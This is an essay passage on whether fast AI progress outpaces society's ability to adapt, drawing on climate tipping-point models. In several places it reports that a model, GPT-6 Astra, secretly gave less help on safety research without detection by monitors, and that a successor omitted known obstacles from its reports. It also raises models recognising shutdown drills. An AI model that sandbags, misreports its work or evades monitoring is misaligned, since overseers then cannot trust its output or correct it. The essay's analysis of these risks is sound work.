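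Protection could fall further behind even if the cause is innocent. Suppose AI doubles the speed of capability research but gives safety research only ten-sixteenths as much extra help. Safety research then runs about 1.6 times as fast as before, but its lag behind capability research grows by almost a quarter. For anything AI doesn't speed up, such as a parliamentary timetable, the lag doubles. The test measured completed items, not research speed, so these figures are only illustrative. Developers can avoid some of the problem by switching models. One OpenAI researcher made no progress for days with Astra on a study of AI sabotage, then advanced quickly with a different model.

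False results may matter more than lost time. If a model quietly does less than researchers asked, they may conclude that a good safety method doesn't work. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to help less without telling the user in 0.25 percent of real safety requests and 0.11 percent of capability requests. Those rates count only the cases in which the model wrote the decision down. In most of the sessions that first worried OpenAI's researchers, it left no such record, and the company's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

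AI's help with safeguards could in principle make rapid progress either safer or more dangerous, but the evidence from 2026 points towards greater danger. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned AI.

AI could also make people slower to adapt. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to adapt as a stock that people build up by solving unfamiliar problems themselves and lose when their work becomes routine. With his illustrative numbers, the stock settles at about 95 percent of its maximum without AI. If AI replaces people's own problem-solving and its use stays above 58 percent of the maximum, the stock falls to zero. Ending AI use restores the stock only if at least 5 percent of it is left. AI that prompts people to explore more possibilities builds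 the stock up instead.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes another simulation, in which human capability falls from 0.59 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 as AI capability rises from 0.85 to 0.95. Both thresholds are levels of AI use or capability, so reaching them slowly would only postpone the loss. Either model, if right, would support those who stress the size of the change. It would also mean that a slowdown in which people rely heavily on AI could leave them less able to use the extra time.

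### Foresight and rivalry

Meltwater can't react to a forecast, but people can prepare for a change before it arrives. Suppose they have a response time of five years and act on an accurate forecast of where AI will be in three. The lag then settles at

speed × (response time − foresight),

so they fall only as far behind as they would with a response time of two years and no forecast. This makes speed less dangerous, provided that the forecast is right about the kind of change as well as its pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of how forecasts go wrong. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, which such rules may miss.

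Expectations can also bring the damage forward. WTW points out that if insurers become worried enough about the future effects of climate change, the market could tip before those effects are fully felt. Similarly, Powell's declining state fights before its rival grows strong.

Rivalry makes matters worse because each developer or country speeds up when it expects the others to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that sustained rivalry between groups favours technologies that make them more competitive, whatever the effect on human welfare. It adds that if safety rules differ between countries, development may move to those with the weakest oversight. A slowdown promised a year in advance could even cause a rush if companies tried to get as far as possible before it took effect.

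Developers sometimes hold back. In a September essay published by OpenAI, Pachocki wrote that the company would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, but that broader interventions were required. On balance, rivalry probably makes rapid change more dangerous in AI than in an ocean, because it speeds up AI development regardless of whether anyone is ready.

This difference is smaller if we compare AI with fossil fuels instead of meltwater. Countries compete over fossil fuels too, and economists have long worried that oil producers would pump faster if they expected a carbon tax. AI is more like the human causes of climate change than the physical response, but the theory of rate-induced tipping describes the physical response.

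### A stable state and a threshold

Researchers can find the stable state and the threshold of a model ocean by holding the forcing constant and waiting for the model to settle. This method cannot be applied to society's response to AI, because nobody can hold AI constant and society was already changing long before AI arrived.

*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* notes that a system that never settles may have no single critical rate. AI may therefore have no fixed speed limit to discover.

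The stable state could be a world in which people can still correct or shut down any AI system. The threshold would be the point at which some system could prevent them from doing so. Whether people still have this control is at least partly testable. According to Bensinger, OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was developing automated shutdown capabilities. Regular drills could show whether these work on each new model, but passing a drill would not show how close a model was to the threshold, particularly if the model recognised the drill.

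The missing threshold weakens strong claims on both sides. Those who want to slow AI can't promise that a modest slowdown would bring the pace below a critical rate and avert disaster altogether, because the damage might instead fall a little with each small reduction in speed. Those who want to go faster can't assume that society has a margin to spare just because it has coped so far. Systems in these models often look healthy until shortly before they tip.

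### No completed case

Palaeontologists can compare 45 intervals of warming and cooling, and ice cores record about 25 abrupt warmings. No transition to transformative AI has been completed, so nobody can check whether slower transitions turn out better.

Even one or two cases would not show whether fast transitions are more dangerous than slow ones. Suppose that fast transitions ended in disaster half the time and slow ones a tenth of the time. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 20 transitions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this very large difference. Civilisation would not go through 40 such transitions, and the fossil record has barely enough cases to separate the effect of a change's speed from that of its size.

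Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem in the systems they study. Records of both the outside change and its outcome are often missing or cover only a few cases, and researchers lack general statistical methods for fitting models with abrupt transitions. When they wrote, nobody had explicitly tested for rate-induced transitions even in forests, one of their main examples. They therefore recommend testing speed-based explanations against alternatives, which would also be good practice for AI.

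Given the lack of cases, estimates of how much a slowdown would help have to come from theory, expert judgement and smaller events, so they deserve less confidence than estimates for the ocean. The lack of cases doesn't make speed more or less dangerous.

### Slower emissions and slower AI

Cutting the rate of carbon emissions usually reduces total warming as well as its speed. If the world emitted 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 30 years and then switched entirely to clean energy, it would warm by about 0.54 °C over that time. If it emitted half as much each year before the same switch, it would warm by 0.27 °C. The slower path is safer even if the speed of warming has no effect on risk.

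Most arguments about pacing AI assume that development reaches the same level later. No equivalent of clean energy is due to replace AI and end the need for further progress, so halving the pace for 30 years would only delay the remaining development. The benefits of slowing AI therefore depend on what people do with the extra time, whereas slower emissions bring a benefit automatically. Climate studies in which the slower scenario also ends with less warming can't support the case for pacing AI.

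This makes slowing AI look less valuable than slowing emissions, but the assumption of a fixed endpoint could be wrong. With more time, countries might agree to stop at some level, or developers might find a safer design that makes the most dangerous one unnecessary. The slowdown would then reduce the size of the change as well as its speed. Defending pacing for this reason means arguing that it would change where AI ends up, which requires evidence about politics and technology that ocean models don't provide.

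AI is also easier to reverse than warming, at least for now. A company can withdraw a dangerous model within hours, while much of the carbon dioxide from a power station stays in the air for centuries. A brief mistake with AI is therefore less harmful than one with emissions as long as the model can be shut down, but possibly much more harmful once shutdown no longer works.

### The ratio that remains

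Part of the argument from speed needs no analogy. Vasconcelos and colleagues' model contains the lag model from the first section, with a response time of 1/α. If outside conditions change at a constant speed r, the lag settles at

r/α,

the speed of the change divided by the speed of the response. This applies to anything that adapts in this way, whether or not it has a basin of attraction.

In the rest of their model, the healthy state disappears if the lag exceeds 1, so the system can survive an endless change only if r is less than α. They then connect many such systems, each of which helps its neighbours adapt but loses that ability as it deteriorates. In their simulations, the systems with the fewest connections tip first, and the better-connected ones follow as they lose support. For identical systems, the equations give a maximum survivable rate of change of about 0.65α, roughly a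 third lower than for a system whose ability to adapt never weakens. A regulator that depends on outside testers may likewise become slower when the testers fall behind, so measuring each institution on its own could make society look more adaptable than it is.

Calculating r/α for AI is difficult because capability has no standard unit. We can avoid that problem by comparing two lengths of time: the interval between major models and the time it takes to understand and fix a serious failure. If fixes regularly take longer than the interval, unsolved problems accumulate.

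The problem with GPT-6 Astra is one example. OpenAI's researchers noticed it on August 20, two weeks before the model's release, and still had not established the cause when the company published its study 76 days later, on November 4. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

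A single failure is weak evidence about the average, and OpenAI may have chosen to publish one that was unusually hard to fix. Companies could record when they found, understood and fixed every serious failure, and publish those dates alongside the release dates of their new models. Governments could likewise publish when they learned of each new risk and when a rule took effect. If response times shrank as fast as the intervals between models, that would be good evidence that protection was keeping up. If the intervals shrank faster, people would have reason to slow down even without knowing where any threshold lies.
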